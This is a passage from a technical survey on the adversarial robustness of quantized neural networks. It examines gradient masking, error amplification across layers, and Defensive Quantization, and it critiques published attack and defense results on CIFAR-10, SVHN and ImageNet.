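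On the 2-bit network, ZOO succeeded on only about 4% of images, while Carlini-Wagner succeeded on most. ZOO's adversarial examples had an average L2 distortion of only 0.13, compared with 0.60 for Carlini-Wagner's. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that ZOO estimates the gradient better than the straight-through estimator where the surface is smooth. But the averages cover different images, and those on which ZOO succeeded were probably already close to the decision boundary.

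Masking can therefore also hinder a gradient-free attack, which avoids backpropagation but still relies on informative changes in the output. Anyone who checked for masking only with ZOO would have concluded, as Rakin and colleagues did, that activation quantization works.

Activation functions can cause gradient masking even without low precision. The k-winners-take-all defense keeps the k largest activations in a layer at full precision and sets the others to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that a small change to the input can change which activations survive, so the network's predictions change abruptly and its gradients become useless. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the Square Attack reduced such a network's accuracy to 20.44% with 5,000 queries per image, and to 8.0% with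 10,000 queries and ten restarts. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a white-box attack that can also work, using 400 PGD steps and averaging to estimate the gradient better.

### Masking at 8 bits

Eight-bit steps are so fine that one might expect little masking, and AERIAL found none under PGD. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, nevertheless found it with attacks that use only a network's outputs. They tested small networks in the integer format that microcontrollers use. The 8-bit CIFAR-10 network had 87.5% clean accuracy. They attacked it directly and also with examples built on its full-precision version:

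| Attack | Full-precision network | 8-bit network, direct attack | 8-bit network, transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack (L∞) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary attack | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | not tested | 9.8% |

ZOO did not fool the 8-bit network on any additional images, and even the Square Attack nearly failed when run directly against it. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients with finite differences and found that 88% of the entries were zero in the 8-bit network, compared with 73% at 16 bits and 70% at full precision.

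The format probably contributes to this, because it rounds the input and output as well as the activations. A pixel change much smaller than 1/255 is usually rounded away before the first layer. The class probabilities also change only in steps, so when the network is confident, a square that slightly helps the attacker may leave them all unchanged. The Boundary attack uses only the predicted class, so coarse probabilities do not affect it.

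Costa and Pinto also conclude that images lie further from the decision boundary in 8-bit networks, partly because the Boundary attack's average L2 distortion rose from 0.19 to 1.38. Their transfer results contradict this. The AutoAttack examples had an average L2 distortion of 0.17 and reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. Most images therefore have an adversarial example much closer than 1.38 that the Boundary attack did not find.

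They ran no white-box attacks directly on the integer networks because the format does not provide exact gradients. *AERIAL* offers the alternative of attacking a simulation that rounds like the device but allows a straight-through estimator. The simulated 8-bit networks and those running on a small Nvidia computer gave the same answer for 95–98% of inputs, both clean and adversarial. That hardware used full precision for some operations, so a microcontroller might match the simulation less closely.

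*Breaking TinyML* instead trained a substitute model on the predicted classes for 50,000 images, then ran PGD on it with a budget of 8/255. The resulting examples reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network from 85.3% to 38.0% and that of its full-precision version from 84.8% to 40.2%, so the 8-bit network had no advantage under this attack.

### What remains at very small budgets

In newer tests, using fewer bits helps mainly against tiny perturbations. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. Under 20-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, rounding only the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy by 33.47 percentage points, while rounding only the weights raised it by 7.31. At the usual budget of 8/255, a network with 2-bit weights and activations had an accuracy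 of 0.01%.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, tested ImageNet networks with 2- to 8-bit weights and activations. They used FGSM, AutoAttack and PGD in three norms, and also counted the images that survived every attack. Their smallest L∞ budget was 0.5/255, half a brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The results for ResNet-50 show how much the apparent benefit depends on the attack:

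| ResNet-50 | Clean | FGSM | PGD (L∞) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 76.63% | 45.57% | 25.28% | 3.01% |
| 2 bits | 69.83% | 60.08% | 48.25% | 11.12% |

The 2-bit network led by 23 percentage points under PGD alone, but by only 8 points when counting only images classified correctly under every attack. At 8 bits, the corresponding figures were 3.48–6.21%, depending on the quantization method. With the medium and large budgets, accuracy fell to almost zero for both quantized and full-precision networks.

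Xiao and colleagues' combined figure is only an upper bound on robustness, like any adversarial accuracy, although they call it a lower bound. Part of the remaining lead could therefore still come from gradient masking. AutoAttack includes the Square Attack, which did poorly on Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network and Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binarized ResNet-18.

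## Error amplification across layers

Lin and colleagues, who traced the apparent success of tanh-based rounding to gradient masking, also reported that ordinary quantization makes networks easier to fool. They attributed this to error amplification, in which a disturbance grows relative to the signal as it passes through the layers, until rounding can no longer remove it. The term comes from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017), which covers networks without quantization. Some later papers instead use it for the growth of the errors that rounding itself introduces.

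### Noise that grows back

Liao and colleagues trained a second network to remove adversarial noise from ImageNet photographs before Inception v3 classified them. At a budget of 16/255, this denoiser cut the average pixel difference from the clean image from 0.044 to 0.016, yet accuracy stayed at about 14%. To find out why, they measured the disturbance at each layer l:

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁

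Here f_l(x) stands for the layer's activations on the clean image x, and x′ is the perturbed image. On average over 30 images, the perturbation left after denoising grew through the layers. At the top layer, it was almost as large as the perturbation from an untreated adversarial image. Random noise stayed much smaller, so the growth depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size.

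A second denoiser, trained to match the clean image's logits instead of its pixels, supports this. It raised accuracy to 69%, although its images differed more from the originals than the attacked images did. (The attacks did not take either denoiser into account, so these accuracies say little about robustness to an adaptive attacker.)

### The attacker's error and the rounding error

Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, separate the two kinds of error in a single layer. If rounding changes the weights W by ΔW and the attacker changes the layer's input x by Δx, the output before the activation function changes by

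(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

If a weight of 1.30 rounds to 1.33 and an attacker raises its input from 2 to 2.1, the attack term WΔx is 0.13, the rounding term ΔWx is 0.06, and the product of the two errors, ΔWΔx, is only 0.003. The rounding term is present even without an attack, so it can also lower accuracy on clean inputs.

Later layers can enlarge both errors. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) bounds the total rounding error at the output by multiplying the error each layer adds by the Lipschitz constants of all later layers, then summing the results. Suppose each of ten layers adds an error of 0.01. If every layer can stretch errors by a factor of 1.3, the total can reach 0.43, compared with 0.10 if no layer stretches them.

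### The product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a weight matrix and the L2 norm, this is the largest singular value. A ReLU has a constant of 1. For a network f with N successive layers φ₁ to φ_N,

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) · Lip(φ₂) · … · Lip(φ_N)

The bound grows exponentially with depth if the constants stay above 1, which Lin and colleagues describe as the usual case after normal training. But the actual amplification can be far smaller than the bound. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged. A perturbation grows by the full bound only if it enters every layer pointing in the direction that layer stretches most.

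The Lipschitz bound also applies to absolute distances, whereas error amplification is relative to the signal. A layer that multiplies everything by 1.3 has a Lipschitz constant of 1.3, but it leaves the relative error unchanged because the signal grows by the same factor. Rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant, because even a tiny change in the input can shift the output by a full step Δ. However, it increases a difference of d to at most d + Δ.

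### Ten layers at a factor of 1.3

Suppose a perturbation grows by a factor of 1.3 per layer while the signal keeps its size. After ten layers, the perturbation is 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, times as large. With 3-bit activations between 0 and 6, the step size is 0.857, and a perturbation that starts at 0.20 grows as follows:

| Layers passed | Perturbation | Perturbation in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
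| 3 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 3.2 |

An activation of 1.71 lies in the middle of its bucket, which runs from 1.29 to 2.14. A shift of 0.20 keeps it in that bucket, so rounding removes the shift completely. A shift of 0.44 just moves it into the next bucket. A shift of 2.76 takes it to 4.47, which rounds to 4.29, three levels higher.

This explains why rounding stops protecting the deeper layers, but not why a quantized network should do worse than a full-precision one, which undergoes the same shift of 2.76. If values are evenly spread within their buckets, rounding doubles the root-mean-square size of the initial perturbation, from 0.20 to 0.41, but increases the final one by less than 1%. Any extra harm would have to start while the perturbation is still small compared with a quantization step, and later layers would then pass on the enlarged perturbation.

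### Distances between clean and attacked activations

Lin and colleagues measured the disturbance much as Liao and colleagues had, but with the L2 norm:

D(A, A′) = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

One experiment used 128 CIFAR-10 test images to attack a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer image classifier, with budgets from 1 to 8 on the 0–255 scale. It measured the distance between the activations on the clean and adversarial images after the first convolutional layer, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding reduced this distance for small budgets but increased it for budgets above 3. In a quantized VGG-16, the distance grew from layer to layer, and it grew more with fewer bits.

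In their own measurement, rounding already enlarged the disturbance in the first layer at a perturbation budget of 8, so the harm at this budget does not depend on amplification across many layers. This conflicts with their explanation that a perturbation of 8 is small enough for rounding to remove at the image, and that its later growth causes the failure.

### Lower accuracy under FGSM

They then trained Wide ResNets with activations of 1 to 5 bits and attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. The last column gives accuracy under attack as a share of clean accuracy:

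| Activations | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 41% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 32% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 20% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 15% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 21% |

Five-bit rounding barely lowered accuracy on clean images but lowered it by nine percentage points under attack. On VGG-16, it lowered accuracy under attack by about 25 points. The 1-bit result is less informative because that network had hardly learned the task.

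A manufacturer who checks only a network's accuracy on clean inputs could miss a large change in how the network responds to an attack.

### Does amplification cause the drop?

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. With fewer bits, the distances between activations grew and accuracy under FGSM fell, but changing the bit width also changed what each network learned. Lin and colleagues did not vary the amplification separately in these networks. They came closest with their own defense, Defensive Quantization, which adds a training penalty to limit the Lipschitz constants. The size of the disturbance also predicts errors imperfectly, since a large change in the activations causes no error unless it favors another class.

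A bigger problem is that FGSM takes only one step. Lin and colleagues also attacked the full-precision Wide ResNet with PGD, using ten steps of 1/255 for the budget of 8/255:

| Budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 59% | 56% |
| 8/255 | 39% | 1% |
| 16/255 | 29% | 0% |

The full-precision network's robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 1%, and its 39% accuracy under FGSM mostly reflects the weakness of the attack. The 3-bit network's 14% is not evidence that it is less robust, because the full-precision network has almost no robustness itself. The results show only that a single gradient step works better against the quantized networks than against the full-precision one.

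A smaller perturbation budget would allow a fairer comparison, but Lin and colleagues published no PGD results for ordinary quantized networks without adversarial training. Their PGD attack would also have been too weak at 2/255, because under their rule it would run for only two steps.

Their black-box test is better evidence of a real difference. Adversarial examples built on a separate VGG-16 also fooled the quantized networks more often than the full-precision one. These examples were built without the target's gradients, so the gap can't come only from FGSM having more useful gradients on the quantized networks. It suggests that ordinary quantization makes a network more sensitive to at least some perturbations, but not that it reduces worst-case robustness.

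### Later tests of the claim

Song, Fallon and Li say they repeated Lin and colleagues' experiments and got similar results. In their own tests on MNIST, rounding only the weights to 3 bits lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 4.4% to 2.6% under PGD and from 93.3% to 90.1% under strong transferred FGSM examples, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. These changes are in the same direction as those Lin and colleagues found, but they are small.

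Two results described earlier contradict the claim. Bernhard and colleagues found higher accuracy under FGSM at 2 bits than at full precision on CIFAR-10, at almost the same budget. Xiao and colleagues found the same on ImageNet, at a budget of only 0.5/255.

The size of the perturbation budget may explain part of the conflict. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, 2-bit activations helped against PGD at 1/255, but low precision gave almost no protection at 8/255. This fits the measurement in which rounding reduced the first-layer disturbance only for budgets below 3. Gradient masking may still account for some of the benefit at 1/255. Budget size does not explain the disagreement with Bernhard and colleagues, whose budget was nearly the same, but different quantizers and training methods could.

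On MNIST, Gorsline and colleagues found the opposite dependence on perturbation budget, with fewer bits helping only against the stronger FGSM attacks. But they rounded only the weights, and their networks had a single hidden layer, so errors had few layers in which to grow.

Li and colleagues attribute the conflicting conclusions mainly to whether and at what stage each study used adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks allow a more meaningful comparison at 8/255 because they keep some accuracy under PGD. In the 2-bit ReLU6 experiment by Lin and colleagues, quantization lowered accuracy under white-box PGD by less than two percentage points. When Li and colleagues rounded an adversarially trained network to 4 bits after training, its accuracy under PGD rose slightly, from 46.4% to 47.8%. Neither experiment produced the steep decline seen under FGSM.

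The effect seems negligible at 8 bits. In *AERIAL*, PGD left one brain-signal classifier with 22.8% accuracy at full precision and 22.5–22.6% at 8 bits. For a second classifier, the figures were 42.4% and 42.1%.

### Measuring the error that rounding adds

Song, Fallon and Li propose using the Lipschitz constant of ΔW, the rounding error in a layer's weights, to measure amplification. A value above 1 indicates that the error is amplified. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 3-bit weights, the constant exceeded 2 in the final layer but was below 1 in the four layers before it.

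This constant limits how much new error a layer can add for an input of a given size. How much the layer enlarges errors from earlier layers depends on its full weight matrix, so whether the constant is above or below 1 does not determine whether the layer amplifies them. A layer with a constant of 0.5 can still add an error half as large as its input.

The follow-up paper, *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (Song, Ranjan and Li, 2021), sets separate limits on the constants of the rounded weights and of ΔW. Its method starts every layer at one bit and adds bits until both constants are within their limits. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy was 87.3% at full precision, 19.8% with evenly spaced 3-bit weights and 33.9% with logarithmically spaced 3-bit weights. Choosing 2, 3 or 4 bits for each layer, with logarithmic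 spacing, raised it to 81.8%. Accuracy under white-box PGD was then 48.6%, slightly above the 46.8% at full precision.

In the layers where the bit width changed, the average constant of ΔW stayed at 0.26, but its standard deviation fell from 0.39 to 0.13, so a few layers with large rounding errors had probably caused most of the damage. The average constant of the rounded weights barely changed, from 1.03 to 0.96, so weaker amplification of the attacker's perturbation probably explains little of the recovery.

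*QUANOS* (2020) also sets each layer's precision, but bases it on the layer's sensitivity to adversarial noise. It reports 3–4% higher adversarial robustness than uniform 8-bit quantization. Song, Ranjan and Li object that it measures this sensitivity only with white-box FGSM and ignores the rounding error.

### Does rounding error grow with depth?

Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, added random noise to the weights and activations throughout a network, in proportion to their typical size, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. In simple fully connected networks, the effect grew roughly with the square root of depth. Independent errors add up this way even if no layer enlarges them. At that rate, going from 10 to 40 layers doubles the effect, whereas if each layer enlarged errors by a factor of 1.3, the 30 extra layers would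 multiply an early error by about 2,600.

In standard convolutional networks and vision transformers, the effect stayed level or fell slightly with depth after training. In the language model GPT-2, it halved between the 12-layer and 48-layer versions. The noise needed to halve the model's accuracy at predicting the next token doubled, from 15% to 30% of the typical size of the values. (The larger versions also have wider layers, so depth may not be the only reason.)

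These results are evidence against steady exponential growth of rounding errors, but they do not rule out growth under attack. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* argues that rounding errors in language models usually cancel out, but that an adversarial perturbation can make them reinforce one another over dozens of layers. Experiments with random noise cannot test that argument, because adversarial perturbations can grow much more than random ones in the same network, as Liao and colleagues found.

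## Defensive Quantization: controlling the Lipschitz constant

Lin and colleagues proposed Defensive Quantization (DQ) to counter error amplification. DQ rounds a network's activations and also trains its layers not to enlarge differences between inputs. In their measurements, rounding reduced the disturbance in the first layer for perturbation budgets below about 3/255. They argued that if the disturbance stayed that small in every layer, rounding would remove it and so defend the network. DQ considerably raised accuracy under FGSM, but PGD still fooled the network on nearly every image unless the network was also adversarially trained.

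### How DQ changes a network

DQ rounds activations, not weights. In each layer, a convolution computes weighted sums, and batch normalization rescales every channel to a standard range and multiplies it by a learned factor. ReLU6 then cuts the values off below 0 and above 6, and a uniform quantizer rounds them to 2ⁿ levels. For training, Lin and colleagues write the straight-through estimator as

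y = x + stop_gradient[Q(x) − x]

The software treats the bracket as a constant in the backward pass, so the derivative is 1.

The second component is a penalty on every weight matrix W, added to the usual classification loss L_CE:

L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty avoids computing a layer's Lipschitz constant, which is its largest singular value and takes too long to compute at every training step. *Gradient ℓ₁ Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the penalty equals the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ of W. A singular value of 2 adds 9 to this sum, one of 1.1 adds 0.04 and one of 0.5 adds 0.56, so training pulls them all toward 1.

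The third component concerns residual connections, which add a block's input x to its output F(x). *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) bounds the Lipschitz constant of such a block by 1 plus the constant of F. Even if F does not enlarge the difference between two inputs, each block can double it, and twelve blocks could enlarge it 4,096 times. DQ replaces the sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)F(x), whose constant is at most 1 if the constant of F is at most 1. The network learns the two coefficients, and after every update the training procedure moves them to the nearest non-negative pair that sums to 1. For example, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4.

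Lin and colleagues took both the penalty and the weighted averages from *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017), a defense for full-precision networks. Their own contribution was to combine these with rounding.

### Rows, columns and singular values

The formula does not quite match its explanation. Lin and colleagues want the rows of each weight matrix to be orthogonal and have length 1, which means WWᵀ = I. But the formula uses WᵀW, which contains the inner products of the columns. If W is the single row (0.6, 0.8), it has length 1 and should incur no penalty, yet ‖WᵀW − I‖² is 1.

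This mismatch is harmless because the two versions differ only by a constant, the number of columns minus the number of rows, and so have the same gradient. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves the same equivalence for convolutions written as matrices. The formula in Cisse and colleagues has the same mismatch, but the update rule they derive from it uses WWᵀ.

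Alizadeh and colleagues object that the penalty is too strict. A layer can't enlarge differences if its largest singular value is at most 1, but DQ also pushes the small singular values up. They suspect this extra constraint makes training harder.

Equal singular values do, however, prevent a layer from amplifying error relative to the signal. Without them, a layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can preserve the perturbation but halve the signal, which doubles the relative error. But a square matrix whose singular values are all 1 preserves the length of every perturbation, so it does not reduce the attacker's noise, although Lin and colleagues hoped it would. Any reduction has to come from the rounding or some other part of the network.

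### The penalty does not bound a convolution

A convolution applies the same small kernel at every position in the image. DQ flattens the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and penalizes that matrix. But the patches the kernel covers at neighboring positions overlap, so with a 3×3 kernel, each input value contributes to nine outputs per channel.

A 3×3 kernel whose nine entries are all 1/3 has length 1 when written as a row, so the penalty is zero. But if a perturbation raises every pixel by 0.1, each output rises by 9 × 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The layer triples the perturbation, which is the worst case for a 3×3 kernel that satisfies the constraint.

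Cisse and colleagues correct for the overlap by scaling down the output, which would mean dividing it by 3 for a 3×3 kernel. Lin and colleagues do not mention this step.

Several other papers confirm that the flattened kernel is a poor proxy for the convolution itself. Wang and colleagues prove that an orthogonal flattened kernel is necessary but not sufficient for an orthogonal convolution, unless the stride is large enough that the kernel's positions do not overlap. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, compute the convolution's exact singular values with a Fourier transform and note that the flattened kernel's largest singular value is "often quite different" from the convolution's. Gouk and colleagues compared these two values for randomly chosen single filters and found them very different every time.

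The penalty covers only the weight matrices, so it also does not limit how much batch normalization amplifies differences. If a channel's standard deviation is 0.2 and its learned factor is 1, normalization multiplies every difference in that channel by 5. Batch normalization would also largely undo the correction for overlap, because dividing a convolution's output by 3 divides its standard deviation by 3, and normalization then scales the output back up.

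### Rounding breaks the guarantee

Even if every convolution and normalization had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the rounded network would not, because rounding can widen a difference by up to one step Δ in every layer. In the bound from *When Bits Break Recourse*, these errors add up even if no layer enlarges them. With 3-bit activations between 0 and 6, Δ is 0.857, so the bound on an initial difference of 0.20 grows to 8.77 after ten layers. The bound then guarantees nothing, since two activations in this range can never differ by more than 6.

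The extra error is also large when measured over a whole layer. An attack with a budget of 8/255 on a small color image has an L2 norm of up to 1.74. Suppose a convolution preserves this norm and spreads the disturbance evenly over 16,384 activations, changing each by about 0.014. If the activations are evenly spread within their buckets, a single 3-bit rounding step increases the L2 norm of the disturbance to about 14, eight times its size before rounding.

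The first-layer measurement suggests that real activations may behave better, so the case for DQ depends on that measurement and not on the Lipschitz bound. Lin and colleagues did not publish layer-by-layer measurements for DQ networks, which would have tested their explanation directly.

### Accuracy under FGSM

Lin and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with three values of β and attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Their accuracies under attack, with the ordinary networks for comparison, were:

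| β | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary) | 39.3% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 19.0% | 30.2% |
| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% |

DQ removed the large drop in accuracy that rounding had caused under FGSM. Every DQ network also had a clean accuracy of 95.1–95.9%, slightly higher than the ordinary full-precision network. With 1-bit activations, clean accuracy rose from 42.0% to more than 95%, so the penalty makes low-precision networks easier to train.

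Most of the gain in robustness comes from the Lipschitz regularization rather than from rounding. At β = 0.001, the full-precision network improved by 9.8 percentage points, from 39.3% to 49.1%. The best quantized network reached 51.8%, 2.7 points more.

Even the 2.7-point difference overstates the benefit, because it compares the best of five quantized networks with a single full-precision one. On average, the five quantized networks were 1.1 points worse than full precision at β = 0.0003, equal at 0.0006 and 1.8 points better at 0.001. Lin and colleagues state that fewer bits help more because coarser rounding removes larger perturbations. The results at the smallest β fit this explanation, but at β = 0.001 the 5-bit network did best.

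The 9.8 points may not come from the penalty alone either, since DQ also changes the residual connections. Cisse and colleagues tested full-precision CIFAR-10 networks with an orthogonality constraint, both alone and combined with weighted averages in the residual connections. When the norm of the FGSM perturbation was about a hundredth of the image's, accuracy was 76.6% for the ordinary network, 78.8% with the constraint alone and 81.8% with both changes. When the perturbation was about twice as large, the constraint alone lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 61.4%, while both changes together raised it to 69.1%.

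In another test, with 4-bit activations, accuracy under attack peaked at β = 0.002 and slowly declined at higher values. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to excessive regularization. They used β = 0.002, with 1-bit activations, for their remaining robustness tests.

### Accuracy under PGD

Those tests compared networks with and without DQ on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Some of the networks also used feature squeezing (here 5-bit input rounding and a median filter) or adversarial training. R+FGSM is a version of FGSM that takes a random step before computing the gradient. For the transferred attacks, Lin and colleagues built the examples on a separately trained VGG-16. Each cell gives the accuracy without and then with DQ, at a budget of 8/255:

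| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8 → 95.9% | 39 → 53% | 1 → 4% | 63 → 59% | 64 → 50% |
| CIFAR-10, feature squeezing | 94.1 → 94.9% | 35 → 48% | 2 → 6% | 62 → 62% | 70 → 70% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on R+FGSM | 91.6 → 94.0% | 52 → 63% | 43 → 50% | 89 → 91% | 91 → 92% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD | 86.6 → 87.5% | 46 → 53% | 44 → 50% | 83 → 86% | 83 → 86% |
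| SVHN, ordinary | 96.8 → 96.7% | 42 → 45% | 5 → 10% | 62 → 63% | 58 → 60% |
| SVHN, feature squeezing | 96.3 → 96.2% | 34 → 42% | 3 → 6% | 61 → 63% | 56 → 59% |
| SVHN, trained on R+FGSM | 96.6 → 96.6% | 53 → 59% | 30 → 47% | 74 → 80% | 83 → 89% |

Without adversarial training, DQ kept 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM but only 4% under PGD. Its robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 4%, and nearly all of its apparent robustness under FGSM came from the weakness of a one-step attack. At 16/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% with or without DQ.

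This PGD attack was not particularly strong. It used steps of 1/255 and took ten of them at a budget of 8/255. If the random start places a pixel at the lower edge of its range, ten steps can bring it only to 2/255 above its original value, even though the best position may be 8/255 above. The typical settings that Gupta and Ajanthan used, with twenty steps of 2/255, let a pixel cross the whole range and back.

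At 2/255, DQ raised accuracy under PGD from 56% to 62% on CIFAR-10. This looks like the small-budget benefit that rounding should provide, but PGD took only two steps. At the same budget, FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD did on most of the networks, including all the adversarially trained ones. This can be a sign of gradient masking, but the short attack is enough to explain it here, since the pattern also appears in networks without DQ.

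### The black-box results

Lin and colleagues write that DQ "consistently improves the black-box robustness", but their table contradicts this for ordinary training on CIFAR-10. DQ lowered accuracy under transferred PGD from 90% to 87% at a budget of 2/255, from 64% to 50% at 8/255 and from 42% to 27% at 16/255. It also lowered accuracy under transferred FGSM at the two smaller budgets, and raised it only at the largest. With feature squeezing, DQ barely changed accuracy under either transferred attack.

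The claim does hold for the adversarially trained networks at 8/255, and for SVHN, where the gains without adversarial training were only one to three points. It also holds if we compare DQ with ordinary quantized networks instead of full-precision ones. In Lin and colleagues' plots of that comparison under FGSM, DQ did better in both the white-box and black-box settings.

The drop at 8/255 and the gain under white-box FGSM are both 14 points. The drop may occur because DQ makes a network respond to perturbations more like a VGG-16, which would help examples transfer without changing worst-case robustness. Alternatively, DQ's gradients may mislead a one-step attack, a problem that examples made on another network avoid. Transferred PGD left slightly less accuracy than white-box FGSM on the DQ network (50% vs. 53%), whereas white-box FGSM was stronger by 25 points on the ordinary network.

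### DQ with adversarial training

The best results come from combining DQ with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, DQ raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50% for networks trained on PGD examples and from 43% to 50% for those trained on R+FGSM examples. On SVHN it added 17 points. Better clean accuracy alone cannot explain these gains, since the network trained on PGD examples kept 51% of its clean accuracy under attack without DQ and 57% with it.

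For this training, Lin and colleagues drew the perturbation budget at random, up to 16/255, for each batch. About two thirds of the draws fall below 8/255. They chose R+FGSM over plain FGSM because training on plain FGSM examples produced severe gradient masking. A network trained that way kept 94% accuracy under white-box FGSM but only 52% under transferred FGSM.

These experiments cannot show whether rounding contributed anything, because the DQ networks had 1-bit activations, the penalty and weighted averages, while the comparison networks had none of these. Lin and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained, full-precision network with the penalty and weighted averages. In the FGSM experiments, where they did make that comparison, rounding accounted for little of the gain.

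### Is there gradient masking?

Lin and colleagues argue that DQ does not mask gradients. The straight-through estimator supplies a gradient where rounding has none, which they say removes the problem of obfuscated gradients. They also point to similar trends under white-box and black-box attacks. When they retested tanh-based rounding, they found masking with tanh but not with ReLU6.

The table gives them some further support. At 8/255, white-box PGD was stronger than FGSM and than both transferred attacks on every network, and larger budgets always lowered accuracy unless it was already at 0%. For DQ without adversarial training, gradient masking hardly matters, because PGD succeeds on almost every image.

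The 50% achieved with adversarial training may be too high, because the straight-through estimator only substitutes for the true gradient and is least reliable for 1-bit activations. In tests by Bernhard and colleagues, BIM, which relies on such a substitute, overestimated the robust accuracy of a network with 1-bit weights and activations by at least 50 points. Their network kept ordinary residual connections and had no adversarial training or orthogonality penalty, so DQ may not have the same problem. But if PGD overestimated the accuracy of the DQ network by six points more than that of its full-precision counterpart, the advantage on CIFAR-10 would disappear.

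The transfer test does not rule this out, because it was weak against adversarially trained networks. It lowered the accuracy of the network trained with DQ and PGD only from 87.5% to 86%. The examples in the tanh retest, which came from an adversarially trained VGG-16, reduced accuracy much more, but Lin and colleagues report no such attack on DQ.

No one seems to have published an adaptive attack on DQ. A good test would include a longer PGD attack, SPSA, and adversarial examples transferred from a copy of the DQ network with the rounding removed. That copy has the same weights as the DQ network and gives far better gradients than an unrelated VGG-16.

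### Independent tests

Tao and Wong (2022), in *ODG-Q*, retested DQ while evaluating a defense of their own. They trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and rounded both the weights and the activations to 4 bits. With a budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps, they found:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, ordinary | 88.0% | 42.3% | 21.2% | not reported | not reported |
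| 4 bits, ordinary | 87.5% | 31.1% | 9.1% | 43.9% | 22.8% |
| 4 bits, DQ | 84.7% | 45.9% | 24.3% | 41.0% | 29.7% |
| 2 bits, ordinary | 86.0% | 46.8% | 24.4% | not reported | not reported |

As in the original experiments, DQ made up for the drop from 4-bit rounding and brought the network slightly above full precision. It lengthened training by only 14%, whereas adversarial training with five PGD steps took nine times as long as ordinary training. But DQ lowered clean accuracy by almost three points instead of raising it, and the network also did worse against transferred FGSM.

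The comparison overstates the benefit of DQ, because ordinary networks did worse at 4 bits than at any other precision tested. Ordinary networks with 1, 2, 3 and 8 bits kept between 18% and 25% accuracy under PGD, and the 2-bit network did as well as the 4-bit network with DQ.

The attack was probably also too weak to rank these defenses. It left an undefended full-precision network with 21% accuracy, whereas attacks with the same budget left 1% in the experiments by Lin and colleagues and 0% in those by Gupta and Ajanthan. The defense that Tao and Wong propose kept 81% accuracy under white-box PGD but only about 47% under transferred PGD, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. The white-box attack should be stronger than the transferred one, as it was on the DQ network.

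Alizadeh and colleagues reimplemented the penalty to test whether it helps a network keep its clean accuracy when the network is quantized after training. Lin and colleagues had reported a similar side benefit for networks trained with 4-bit activations. Clean accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.1% with ReLU6 and from 93.5% to 95.1% with ReLU1, which cuts activations off at 1. Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to the penalty keeping activations within the quantizer's range.

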